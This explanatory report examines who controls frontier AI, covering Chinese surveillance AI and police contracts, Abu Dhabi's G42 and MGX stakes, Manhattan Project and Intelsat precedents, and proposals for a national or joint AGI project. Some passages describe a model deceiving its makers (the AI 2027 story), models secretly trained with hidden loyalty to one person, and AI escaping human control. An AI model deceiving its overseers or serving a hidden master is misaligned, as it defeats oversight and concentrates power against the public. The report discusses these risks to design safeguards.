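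The researchers combined three sets of records. A database of news reports listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. Nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 included 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. A government register listed new software from 7,837 such companies. Police may buy AI in places where they already expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading. The researchers instead compared each prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) with itself over time. They also used local weather to isolate unrest that had little to do with police budgets. For instance, on days when people were protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm could change whether people protested in a given prefecture.

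| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Unrest rises by one standard deviation | Police AI contracts rise by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or 0.35–0.38 using weather |
| The same | Purchases of surveillance cameras rise by 0.42–0.44 standard deviations |
| Police have one standard deviation more AI | Weather that favours unrest has about a quarter less effect |
| Police have more AI and more cameras | The effect of such weather falls by at least half |
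| A company wins its first police contract after unrest | It produces about 10 more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6% |
| The same | It becomes about three times as likely to start exporting |

A standard deviation measures how widely a figure usually varies. For unrest, it is about 18 events per prefecture per quarter, so the first estimate means that 18 more events led to about 0.7 more police AI contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

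The evidence that surveillance reduces unrest is less precise than the evidence that police buy surveillance technology. In the simplest version of the model, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other agencies outside the police had no statistically significant effect, which makes it less likely that the result is explained by well-run local governments buying more technology and also having fewer protests. The estimate could also overstate AI's effect if news outlets reported a smaller share of protests in heavily watched places. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally allow coverage of local unrest, and that the patterns were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

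The companies gained in commercial markets as well as in sales to government. Police contracts gave them income and large amounts of data, which they could use to develop products for shops or offices. The paper found no sign that companies without contracts lost out. It concludes that repression and innovation reinforced each other, but does not consider AI the main reason for China's political stability, or repression the main source of its AI industry.

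*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest.

This cycle applies less clearly to DeepSeek. Facial-recognition companies sold to the police and trained their systems on police data, while a language-model developer can earn money from businesses and the public and train on text from the internet. The study supports one step in Drago and Laine's argument, that AI can replace some of the police officers a ruler would otherwise need, but it does not show that AI could defeat a national revolt.

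### Abu Dhabi's ruling family and its AI companies

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the brother of the UAE's president, chairs both G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and MGX, which invests in AI abroad. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi.

| Organisation | Tie to the ruling family | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi's government owns it; Sheikh Mansour, another brother, chairs it | Invests the emirate's wealth; co-founded MGX |
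| G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it; Mubadala is a shareholder | Builds models and data centres; co-founded MGX |
| MGX | Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it | Owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which absorbed the developer xAI |

Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that G42 and Mubadala launched MGX in 2024. Their heads, Peng Xiao and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, attended MGX's board meeting in February 2026, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026). The ruler's relatives and senior officials already lead these companies, so the government does not need a golden share in them.

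G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university have released the models Jais and K2 Think, and a government research institute makes the Falcon family. Outsiders can download versions of all three. None competes with the best American models, so the UAE's importance in AI comes mostly from its money and data centres.

In May 2025 G42, OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi designed to draw one gigawatt of power. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. MGX's companies have also bought or planned sites abroad. Their contracted capacity worldwide should exceed eight gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), published by WAM, the UAE's state news agency. Contracted capacity can include data centres that are not yet running.

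The United States has leverage over G42 because the company needs a licence to import advanced American chips. Under American pressure, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it and took a seat on its board. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The elected US government can therefore limit what Abu Dhabi's unelected government builds, but it does so to serve American interests rather than those of people in the UAE.

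### What MGX's shares allow

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares by the close of their first day of trading. Anthropic was then valued at about $1.3 trillion, and a holding is worth at least as much as the gain on it, so MGX must have owned at least 1.5% of the company. MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round.

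NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reported that MGX's fund includes money from institutions and private investors in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, so not all the profit will go to Abu Dhabi. But the UAE has only about a million citizens, so a gain of $20 billion would equal roughly $20,000 for each of them, while 5% of OpenAI would be worth $183 to each American. If AI companies keep growing, a small oil state could come to rely on AI income much sooner than the United States.

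MGX's shares give it little formal power over Anthropic, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold the decisive rights. The public buys Class A shares. Anthropic also has Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, which carry the same economic rights but normally no votes. Whichever class it holds, MGX cannot appoint a majority of the directors or order the company to hand over its model weights.

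A large investor can still have influence. Semafor notes that Anthropic first refused money from the Gulf on moral and national security grounds and later accepted it. Anthropic changed its policy on whose money to take because it needed capital, though this does not show that investors then changed anything about Claude. MGX had the most leverage while Anthropic depended on private funding. Now that Anthropic can sell shares to the public, one investor's threat to skip the next round matters less.

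Data centres could give Abu Dhabi more power than shares do. If OpenAI runs its models in Stargate UAE, their weights will be in a building subject to Emirati law, where the government controls the police and the power supply. Encryption and American operators would make the weights difficult to steal, but the government could still shut the site down and interrupt OpenAI's service, which a shareholder with 1.5% of the company could not do.

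### Who controls the models

| Question | China | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the profits? | Mostly founders and private investors; state funds have small shares | State and royal investors and their partners, including from stakes in American developers |
| Who appoints and dismisses the managers? | Liang at DeepSeek; the state names one of three directors at ByteDance's subsidiary | The ruling family at G42 and MGX; Emirati shareholders have little say at Anthropic |
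| Who decides what the developer trains and releases? | The developers, but regulators must approve public chatbots | G42 and state institutes, within the limits of American chip licences |
| Who may use the most capable version, and for what? | The developers set terms, but the law requires them to help the intelligence services; anyone can run open weights | The rulers can direct the use of Emirati models; American developers set terms for theirs |
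| Who can see inside? | Regulators, state-named directors and, for company records, direct shareholders | The rulers' appointees; MGX sees what its investment terms allow |

The public in both countries has little access to information about the state's dealings with AI developers. People can download DeepSeek's weights and test how the model behaves, but they can't learn from this what officials have asked the company to do.

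### A small shareholder above the courts

The 1% share seems to have added little to the state's power over ByteDance, because regulators could already act against technology companies without a shareholder vote. In April 2018, three years before the sale, they ordered the company to close a popular joke app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. Beraja and colleagues write that the authorities detained Ma for months, but other accounts say only that he disappeared from public view.

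A board seat probably helps officials most by giving them early information. A director can object to a product before its launch, which is easier for everyone than shutting it down afterwards. Companies may also prefer this arrangement because they learn what officials want before breaking a rule.

A 1% stake is too small to give the state much financial reason to avoid damaging a company. An order that destroyed $10 billion of a subsidiary's value would cost a 1% shareholder $100 million. Beraja and colleagues suggest a better reason for restraint: a government that relies on AI for political control will want its suppliers to keep innovating.

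Liang's majority lets him outvote Tencent and every other shareholder, but it does not protect him from the government. If officials told him to stop publishing weights, he would have to comply, because no independent court could overrule them. The state fund's stake of a quarter of 1% would not make that order any more binding.

MGX has less power over Anthropic, in which it owns shares, than the UAE's ruling family has over G42, because Anthropic is outside the UAE's jurisdiction. If MGX demanded more than its contract allowed, Anthropic could refuse and defend itself in an American court. If the ruling family wanted to change how G42 used its models, nobody inside the UAE could refuse and defend that refusal in court.

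## A single national project run by government and companies

China and the UAE have tied several separate developers to the state. A government could go further and combine its leading developers into one project, with officials and company executives sharing decisions. Americans who propose this usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Companies did much of that work but had little say in how the government used the bombs.

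### Who ran the Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and hired companies and universities to do most of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran one uranium plant and Union Carbide ran another. The University of California managed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. At its peak the project employed 130,000 people, according to 80,000 Hours.

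The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants and everything they produced. DuPont did not want a reputation for profiting from weapons, so it took a fee of one dollar above its costs, gave up any patents and asked to leave after the war. General Leslie Groves managed the project under a small committee of military officers and government science advisers, on which no contractor had a seat.

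In 1945 another body, the Interim Committee, advised President Harry Truman on using the bomb and on the future of atomic energy. It heard from executives of four contractors, who were not members. A panel of four physicists also advised the committee, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Many scientists on the project disagreed with the panel's view on using the bomb against Japan, and some petitioned unsuccessfully against its use.

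Hardly anyone in Congress knew what the money was for. As a senator, Truman led an investigation into wasteful war spending, but he left Hanford alone when the secretary of war asked him to. He learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945.

### From state monopoly to private reactors

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. Many of the scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given military officers a large role. Congress passed a different bill, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

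The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the army at the start of 1947. The president appointed its five civilian members, and the Senate confirmed them. The commission owned all the material for bombs and nearly all the plants that could make it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon, and information about making one was secret as soon as anyone thought of it. The president decided how many weapons to build and when the armed forces received them. A joint committee of 18 members of Congress had a legal right to know what the commission was doing.

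Contractors kept working for the new owner. General Electric had replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946, and the University of California continued to run Los Alamos.

Congress opened civilian nuclear power to private firms in stages. From 1954, companies could build and own reactors under licence, though the government owned the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote the nuclear industry and regulate it, a conflict like the one that government shareholdings in AI developers would create. Congress did not split those jobs between two agencies until 1974. Nuclear weapons remained under government control throughout.

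The precedent fits AI poorly in one important way, because there was no commercial nuclear industry to close down in 1946. Anthropic and OpenAI already have customers, shareholders and a combined revenue run rate of $131 billion, so a state monopoly on advanced AI would take away a large existing business.

Unlike the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, AI is not funded mainly by the government. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost 0.4% of US GDP at their peaks, according to figures in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That share would be about $128 billion in 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than five times as much on capital equipment that year, although not all of it was for AI.

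### Proposals for an AI project

The best-known forecast of a national AI project is "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build AGI and then superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human). He expected developers to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site.

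Aschenbrenner suggested running the project as a joint venture between the government, the developers and the cloud companies that supply their computing power, and did not think it required formal nationalisation. He modelled this on the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expected companies to develop civilian uses later, as Boeing built bombers for the air force before using the technology in its 707 airliner.

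He gave several reasons why officials would insist on such a project. They would not let a chief executive alone control what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. No private company could keep out Chinese spies who made stealing its models their top priority. And competing developers would find it hard to slow down together if their newest systems looked dangerous.

The period he named has just begun. In 2026 the US government dealt with developers case by case: it threatened Anthropic, asked OpenAI to delay a model and signed a voluntary accord with six companies. Trump said in October that he would not nationalise the leading developers, which would still allow a joint venture.

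In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it, endorsed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every area of thinking. The program was its top recommendation, according to The Washington Times (2024), out of 32 counted by MeriTalk.

The commission's plan was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggested. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give high priority to those companies' supplies. *The New Cold War* (Snider, 2024) described the plan as a public-private partnership. Congress could adopt it and still leave several developers competing.

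*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) focuses on security. It claims that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers, but outsiders cannot check this claim. It also concedes that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single government project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. Her central proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project. There would be checkpoints before and after a new model's main training, before staff began to use the model, and whenever they gave it access to more data, systems or computing power. At each checkpoint, the project's engineers would have to show the board that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority would have to agree. Any member of the technical staff could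 briefly halt a training run, but longer pauses would need more senior approval.

The nuclear agencies she takes as models differ in power. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, no more than three from one party, and can inspect weapons sites, but the energy department can reject its advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make binding rules. An AI board would need the power to make binding rules too, which only Congress can grant.

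Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately limits the board to questions of technical safety. It could stop the project from training a model that might escape human control, but it would have no power to stop a president from using a safe, obedient model against his opponents. She says the concentration of power deserves serious attention but leaves it outside her study.

### Two fictional councils

Two stories describe how officials and executives might share control. 80,000 Hours invented one of them, "Project Fortress", to illustrate its guide to extreme power concentration. In this story, a company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine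 seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council makes the most important decisions about military AI and the redistribution of income. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and another developer 60% of the country's computing power for AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly abandoned. By 2035 the executives could take over the council outright, but they do not need to.

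*AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes a similar body. After a leak suggests that the newest model from OpenBrain, a leading developer, may be deceiving its makers, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the model because it fears losing to China, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and brings in outside researchers, while the president transfers much of the rival developers' computing power to OpenBrain. The committee ends up with an AI that obeys people and has to decide who should control it.

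The two stories are useful because they point to different weaknesses, though neither is evidence that a council would behave this way. The committee in *AI 2027* has to make a hard decision quickly with poor evidence. In Project Fortress, the council's decisions look orderly, but one member supplies most of what the others know.

### How one project would concentrate power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the most detailed argument that merging developers would concentrate power. "Western" mostly means American here, since the leading developers outside China are in the United States.

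A merged project would have more computing power and staff than any developer has now, and no competitor with the skill and motive to expose what it did wrong. The lead in AI now changes hands so often that a developer that hid a fault or favoured its owners could lose customers to another, a risk a merged project would not face.

Access to AI would also narrow. Anthropic sells its best models partly because it would otherwise lose customers to OpenAI and Google. A single project with no competitors could keep its most capable model for itself and sell the public a much weaker one. If AI became as useful as Forethought expects, people outside the project would be at a disadvantage in business, law and politics.

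Finally, the project would grow closer to the president, who has limited time and attention and can work more closely with one developer than with five. The project would gain the state's resources, and the government would have no independent supplier of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI could accept them because they were separate companies.

A government could limit these effects by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. If they were repealed, the project could stop sharing its technology, whereas a company that needs to share its technology to survive has to keep doing so.

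Forethought also disputes the common view that a single project is inevitable. High costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily only one. Suppose training an advanced model costs $50 billion and selling its services brings in $120 billion. Two developers that split the sales equally would each receive $60 billion, and each could still cover its own $50 billion training cost. A government that wants more influence over AI can also use ordinary defence contracts and partnerships with several companies.

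### Racing and security

Supporters of a single project think it would prevent a dangerous race. If OpenAI expects Anthropic or Google to release a model first, it has a reason to release its own before its safety staff are satisfied. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a government project could set one standard for when to pause, and no domestic competitor would gain by ignoring it.

Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce racing inside the United States, but thinks regulation could achieve some of the same benefit. Competition can also improve safety when developers test one another's models or try to win customers by being more trustworthy.

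The effect on China is harder to predict. If pooling computing power gave the United States a longer lead, it would have time to stop and check a worrying system. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and a large bureaucracy might slow American research. If politicians had created the project to beat China, it might also be harder to pause, even with time to spare.

A single project could also be easier to protect from theft, because the government could concentrate its best security there, while a thief facing several developers needs to break into only one. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing their model weights to a foreign government in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project would still be safer if it attracted enough extra attacks to double its own risk to 20%. But if the government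 helped the three developers halve their risks to 5% each, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 14%, below the single project's 20%.

These numbers are invented, and the true ones are unknown. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research from the RAND Corporation, a think tank, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop theft by determined states. This finding supports helping the companies, but not necessarily merging them. Even the Manhattan Project had spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of an American bomb in August 1949.

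Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought calls the question very unclear, however, and lists ways this guess could be wrong. Its researchers are not security experts, and the government might be unable to protect several developers. Regulation might fail to slow a race between companies. The researchers also put the chance of disaster from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many specialists' estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a slower race, but only if a single project would be slower.

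### Fewer people who can refuse

Aschenbrenner trusts the government with superintelligence partly because American institutions have held for more than two centuries. One check he names is that generals refuse illegal orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that check.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Forethought starts from the idea that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, but applies it to coups. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has to persuade many people to help, or at least not interfere. Some refuse, and others warn the public. If AI systems did these people's jobs and obeyed one leader, that leader would have fewer people to persuade.

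The number of people needed to carry out an illegal order can greatly affect its chance of success. Suppose the order succeeds only if everyone involved obeys, and each person has a 95% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that everyone obeys is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) if the order needs 100 people, but 77% if it needs five.

A leader can often replace an official who refuses an order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon. Richardson and his deputy both resigned, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the resignations caused a public outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency the following year. An AI official might not refuse or resign unless its developers had trained it to refuse illegal orders and alert somebody outside.

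The danger Forethought describes lies in a future where AI surpasses the best human experts and has already replaced many people in the armed forces and government. Forethought thinks that having several competing companies would reduce the danger but not remove it.

A single project would make the danger worse. Developers might train a model to secretly serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. In 2025, the report said this would be very difficult to do to a prominent model without colleagues noticing, but there would be fewer colleagues to notice once AI did most of the development work. If only one project understood the most advanced models, outsiders would struggle to find a hidden loyalty, and no rival system of similar ability could watch for it. The armed forces would also depend on a single supplier, so one fault could affect everything they used.

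### Votes on a nine-seat council

Project Fortress gives the company three of the council's nine seats. Suppose officials hold the other six and decisions require five votes. A voter is decisive if changing its vote would change the result. The Banzhaf measure, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, counts how often a voter is decisive across all possible votes.

If the company's three members always vote together, and each of the six officials independently votes yes or no with equal probability, the officials can vote in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways. The company decides the result when two, three or four officials vote yes, because its three votes then determine whether the total reaches five. This happens in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 of the 64 cases, or 78%.

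An official is decisive only when exactly four of the other eight votes are in favour. This happens when the company and one other official vote yes, or when the company votes no and four other officials vote yes. Those make up 10 of 64 cases, or 16%. The company has three times as many votes as an official but is decisive five times as often.

The result changes completely if officials do as the president tells them.

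| How the officials vote | Votes needed | Company decisive | Each independent official decisive | President decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six independently | 5 | 78% | 16% | No votes |
| Four obey the president, two are independent | 5 | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| All six obey the president | 5 | Never | None | Always |
| All six obey the president | 7 | 50% | None | 50% |

When four officials obey the president, the company's three votes are worth no more than one independent official's vote. When all six obey him, the company's seats are worthless. Requiring a supermajority could restore some of their value, as the last row shows. If a decision needed seven votes, neither the president nor the company could pass anything without the other.

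In the United States, the third row is probably the most realistic, because a president can usually dismiss the officials who work for him. If the courts allowed it, Congress could give the officials fixed terms and stop the president from removing them without good cause. That would make them harder for the president to control, but it would also make the company more powerful, because its three members could still vote together when the officials split. A council would need members from Congress or outside organisations, or fewer company seats, to avoid replacing one dominant group with the other.

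The calculation measures only the power that the voting rules provide. Real officials don't decide at random, and executives from different companies might disagree.

### Who writes the briefing

A council can only vote on what its members know about. When Britain's Board of Control supervised the East India Company, ministers could overrule the directors, but the Company's staff drafted most of the instructions. Apex has a similar but larger advantage in Project Fortress, because AI systems write the drafts and the other council members cannot check those systems.

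A company with moderate influence over what council members read can have as much influence on a vote as one that holds a third of the seats. Suppose a company wants the council to vote yes. If it holds three of the nine seats and the other six members are officials who vote at random, it wins when at least two of them vote yes, which happens in 57 of 64 cases, or 89%. If it instead holds no seats but writes the briefing, and the briefing makes each of the nine officials 70% likely to vote yes, at least five will do so about 90% of the time.

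The difference is greater when one president controls all the officials' votes. The company's three votes then have no effect on the result. But if the president reads the same briefing and follows it 70% of the time, the company still gets the result it wants 70% of the time. In 80,000 Hours' story, the president drops his objection to the merger without being outvoted, because the only forecasts he sees are that blocking it would ruin the country.

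The 70% is an assumption, and officials may be harder to influence. Presidents already get advice from departments with their own interests, and learn to allow for that bias. They can do this because the treasury, the central bank and private economists produce competing forecasts. If every adviser used models from the same project, a second opinion could repeat the bias of the first. In Project Fortress, even ordinary citizens who ask their personal AI about the merger are usually using a weaker version of one of the merging companies' models.

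An independent source of advice may therefore protect a council better than an extra seat would. Congress or the courts could use a model from a different developer, or employ their own experts with full access to the project's model. The council would also need to see the raw test results, because a company could leave results it did not like out of its summaries.

### Knowledge that nobody can seize

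To control a joint project, a government would first have to keep it working. It could take a developer's data centres and weights, but jhallard argues that much of what makes a leading AI developer successful exists only in its researchers' habits and unwritten judgement. Nobody has a reliable method for building the next model, and researchers often cannot explain why one experiment worked far better than expected or why a promising training run failed.

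This knowledge is hard to move even with the researchers' consent. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paying up to tens of millions of dollars each. When jhallard wrote in early 2026, Meta still had not caught up with the leading American developers. One company's difficulties may have other causes, but they suggest that a government could not rebuild a successful team just by bringing its members together.

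Many of the most valuable researchers are already rich and care about how people use their work. If officials treated them badly, they could leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so at present they can easily move to another company. Under a single project, no other leading American developer would be left to hire them. They could still retire, go abroad or do only what their managers required, and the law couldn't force them to come up with good ideas.

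The security that supporters of a national project want could drive some researchers away. Aschenbrenner expects researchers on the project to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. According to jhallard, AI developers employ a meaningful number of people on visas or with dual nationality, who might struggle to get security clearance. Secrecy would also stop colleagues from talking freely.

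In jhallard's imagined takeover, investors fear that the government will seize what they own, so the developer struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government guarantees the payments in return for board seats and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon only weakly supports the financial part of this story, since investors kept backing Anthropic.

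When General Electric replaced DuPont at the Manhattan Project's Hanford site, the site continued to produce plutonium because the reactors and the procedures for running them already existed. Los Alamos depended more on individual scientists, and many of its leaders went back to universities soon after the war. A new operator can run an existing AI model, as at Hanford, but the search for a better one depends more on individual researchers, as the work at Los Alamos did.

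Automation could weaken jhallard's argument, as he acknowledges. If AI takes over more research, a developer that once depended on 200 irreplaceable people might depend on 15 executives instead. Governments know how to pressure executives, whom they can replace or prosecute. A patient government might wait until the staff mattered less and then take control without slowing the work. But by then the staff would also have lost their power to refuse, which would make it more dangerous for one person to control the project.

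### Safeguards

Both of Forethought's studies recommend sharing knowledge and authority among several bodies. Congress could require the project to tell members of both parties what its models can do and who is using them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a precedent, since it had access to information the public never saw. But its members often became keen supporters of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Legislators who are told a project's secrets may also adopt the views of the people running it, and they cannot take their concerns to voters without revealing classified information.

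Courts can act only when somebody brings a case. In 2026 Anthropic had the money and a reason to sue the Pentagon. In a joint project, the company would be the government's partner and might prefer to settle disputes with it privately. A citizen would find it hard to prove that a secret model had harmed her, and the government could ask a judge to exclude evidence that revealed state secrets. Congress could help by giving a particular official or inspector the right to sue the project.

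If several companies supplied AI systems to the armed forces and Congress, those systems could check one another. But this works only if each company trains its own model. If ten companies adapted one model trained by the national project, all ten versions could have the same hidden fault. The companies might still lower prices and widen public access.

Forethought suggests a compromise in which the national project does only the initial training and safety tests, then shares models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. That would limit what the project does with its models, but everyone would still have to trust the people who trained them.

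Outside auditors would need access to the weights, training data and code, and to records of who changed them. They would also have trouble finding experts, because the people who best understood the models would work for the project being inspected. Auditors could use the project's own AI to help them, but it might have the same hidden loyalty they were checking for. An independent developer of similar ability could provide both experts and tools, but a single national project would leave no such developer.

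Limits on use could bar officials from using the models for party politics, require the models to refuse illegal orders, and prevent any one person from controlling large numbers of military systems. Forethought admits that such rules are hard to write. A model may not know which side is right in a constitutional dispute, and a president could claim that an order was legal. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons held in 2026 because the company could refuse to sell. In a joint project, the company could not outvote six officials who obeyed a president's instruction to drop the bans.

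The most reliable of these safeguards keep some part of AI development outside the project. Rules inside the project still matter, and Congress would have the best chance of imposing them before it funded the project, while the project still needed its consent.

### Control under a joint council

The table compares the nuclear monopoly after 1946 with a joint AI project whose council has three company seats and six officials.

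| Question | Atomic Energy Commission | Joint AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the profits? | The state owned the output; contractors received fees | The companies' shareholders, unless the agreement gives the state a share |
| Who appoints and dismisses the managers? | The president chose the commissioners, with the Senate's consent | The council, and so the president if the officials obey him |
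| Who decides what the developer trains and releases? | The commission decided what its plants made, and the president how many weapons to build | The council; under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the safety board could stop it |
| Who may use the most capable version, and for what? | The president controlled the weapons | The president or the council; the public might get only weaker models |
| Who can see inside? | The commission, its contractors and a committee of Congress | The company's engineers; others see what the law requires or the company tells them |

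The commission's contractors knew how to make plutonium, but that knowledge didn't let them change what the president wanted. A company that supplied the council's AI advisers might be able to influence what he wanted. The president would have most of the formal power over a joint AI project, but the company would know more about what its models could do and whose instructions they followed. If the president and the company agreed, nobody else on the council could stop them. The president could dismiss the executives in a disagreement, but he would still need the company's engineers to tell him whether the models had started following his instructions.

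## Ownership shared among several countries

A national AI project would give other countries no vote, though its models could affect their people as much as they affect Americans. Several proposals would share ownership or control across borders. The most detailed is modeled on Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network.

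### How Intelsat shared votes

The United States had the money and technology to build the satellite network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the country brought in partners mainly to win over poorer countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed by one country would have undermined that aim. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their land. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to lead the work, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

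Each member of Intelsat had a quota, which set its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The treaty published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States a quota of 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The American share of the expected $200 million cost was therefore $122 million. Forethought puts the American quota at 60.1%, but the treaty's figure fits the other terms better. Countries that joined later could take at most 17% between them, and the original members' quotas would shrink in proportion.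 At that limit, a 61.0% quota would fall to 50.6%, still a majority, while a 60.1% quota would fall to 49.9%.

The United States held a majority of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and the type of satellite, needed a vote share 12.5 percentage points above the American one. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5 points, so the United States also needed some European support. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra share required for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

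COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the whole system. The other members had some protection against it. COMSAT needed the governing committee's approval for contracts above $500,000 and had to open its accounts to the committee's members. The committee could also choose technicians to help assess designs.

The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement, Intelsat (1971), took effect in 1973 and tied each country's investment to its use of the satellites. No governor on the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could still block the first route if it held 40%, but on a board of 20,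 any 17 governors could overrule it. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It then lost some customers to domestic and regional satellites, and more to fibre-optic cables. Its rules required equal prices for equal services, so when it cut prices to keep customers in rich countries, it also earned less from poor ones. The United States had less reason to support Intelsat after the Cold War, and the members privatised it in 2001.

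### Forethought's version for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design based on the early Intelsat. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought describes the design as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply parts of the chip industry. China and Taiwan could join later. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

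| Holder | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later members, including companies | 23% | Countries only |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Members only |

A country would be in good standing if it did not train very large models without the project's permission and did not attack members. It would receive part of the profits, limited access to the models and a promise from members not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would shut countries not in good standing out of trade in AI. The project would hire a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

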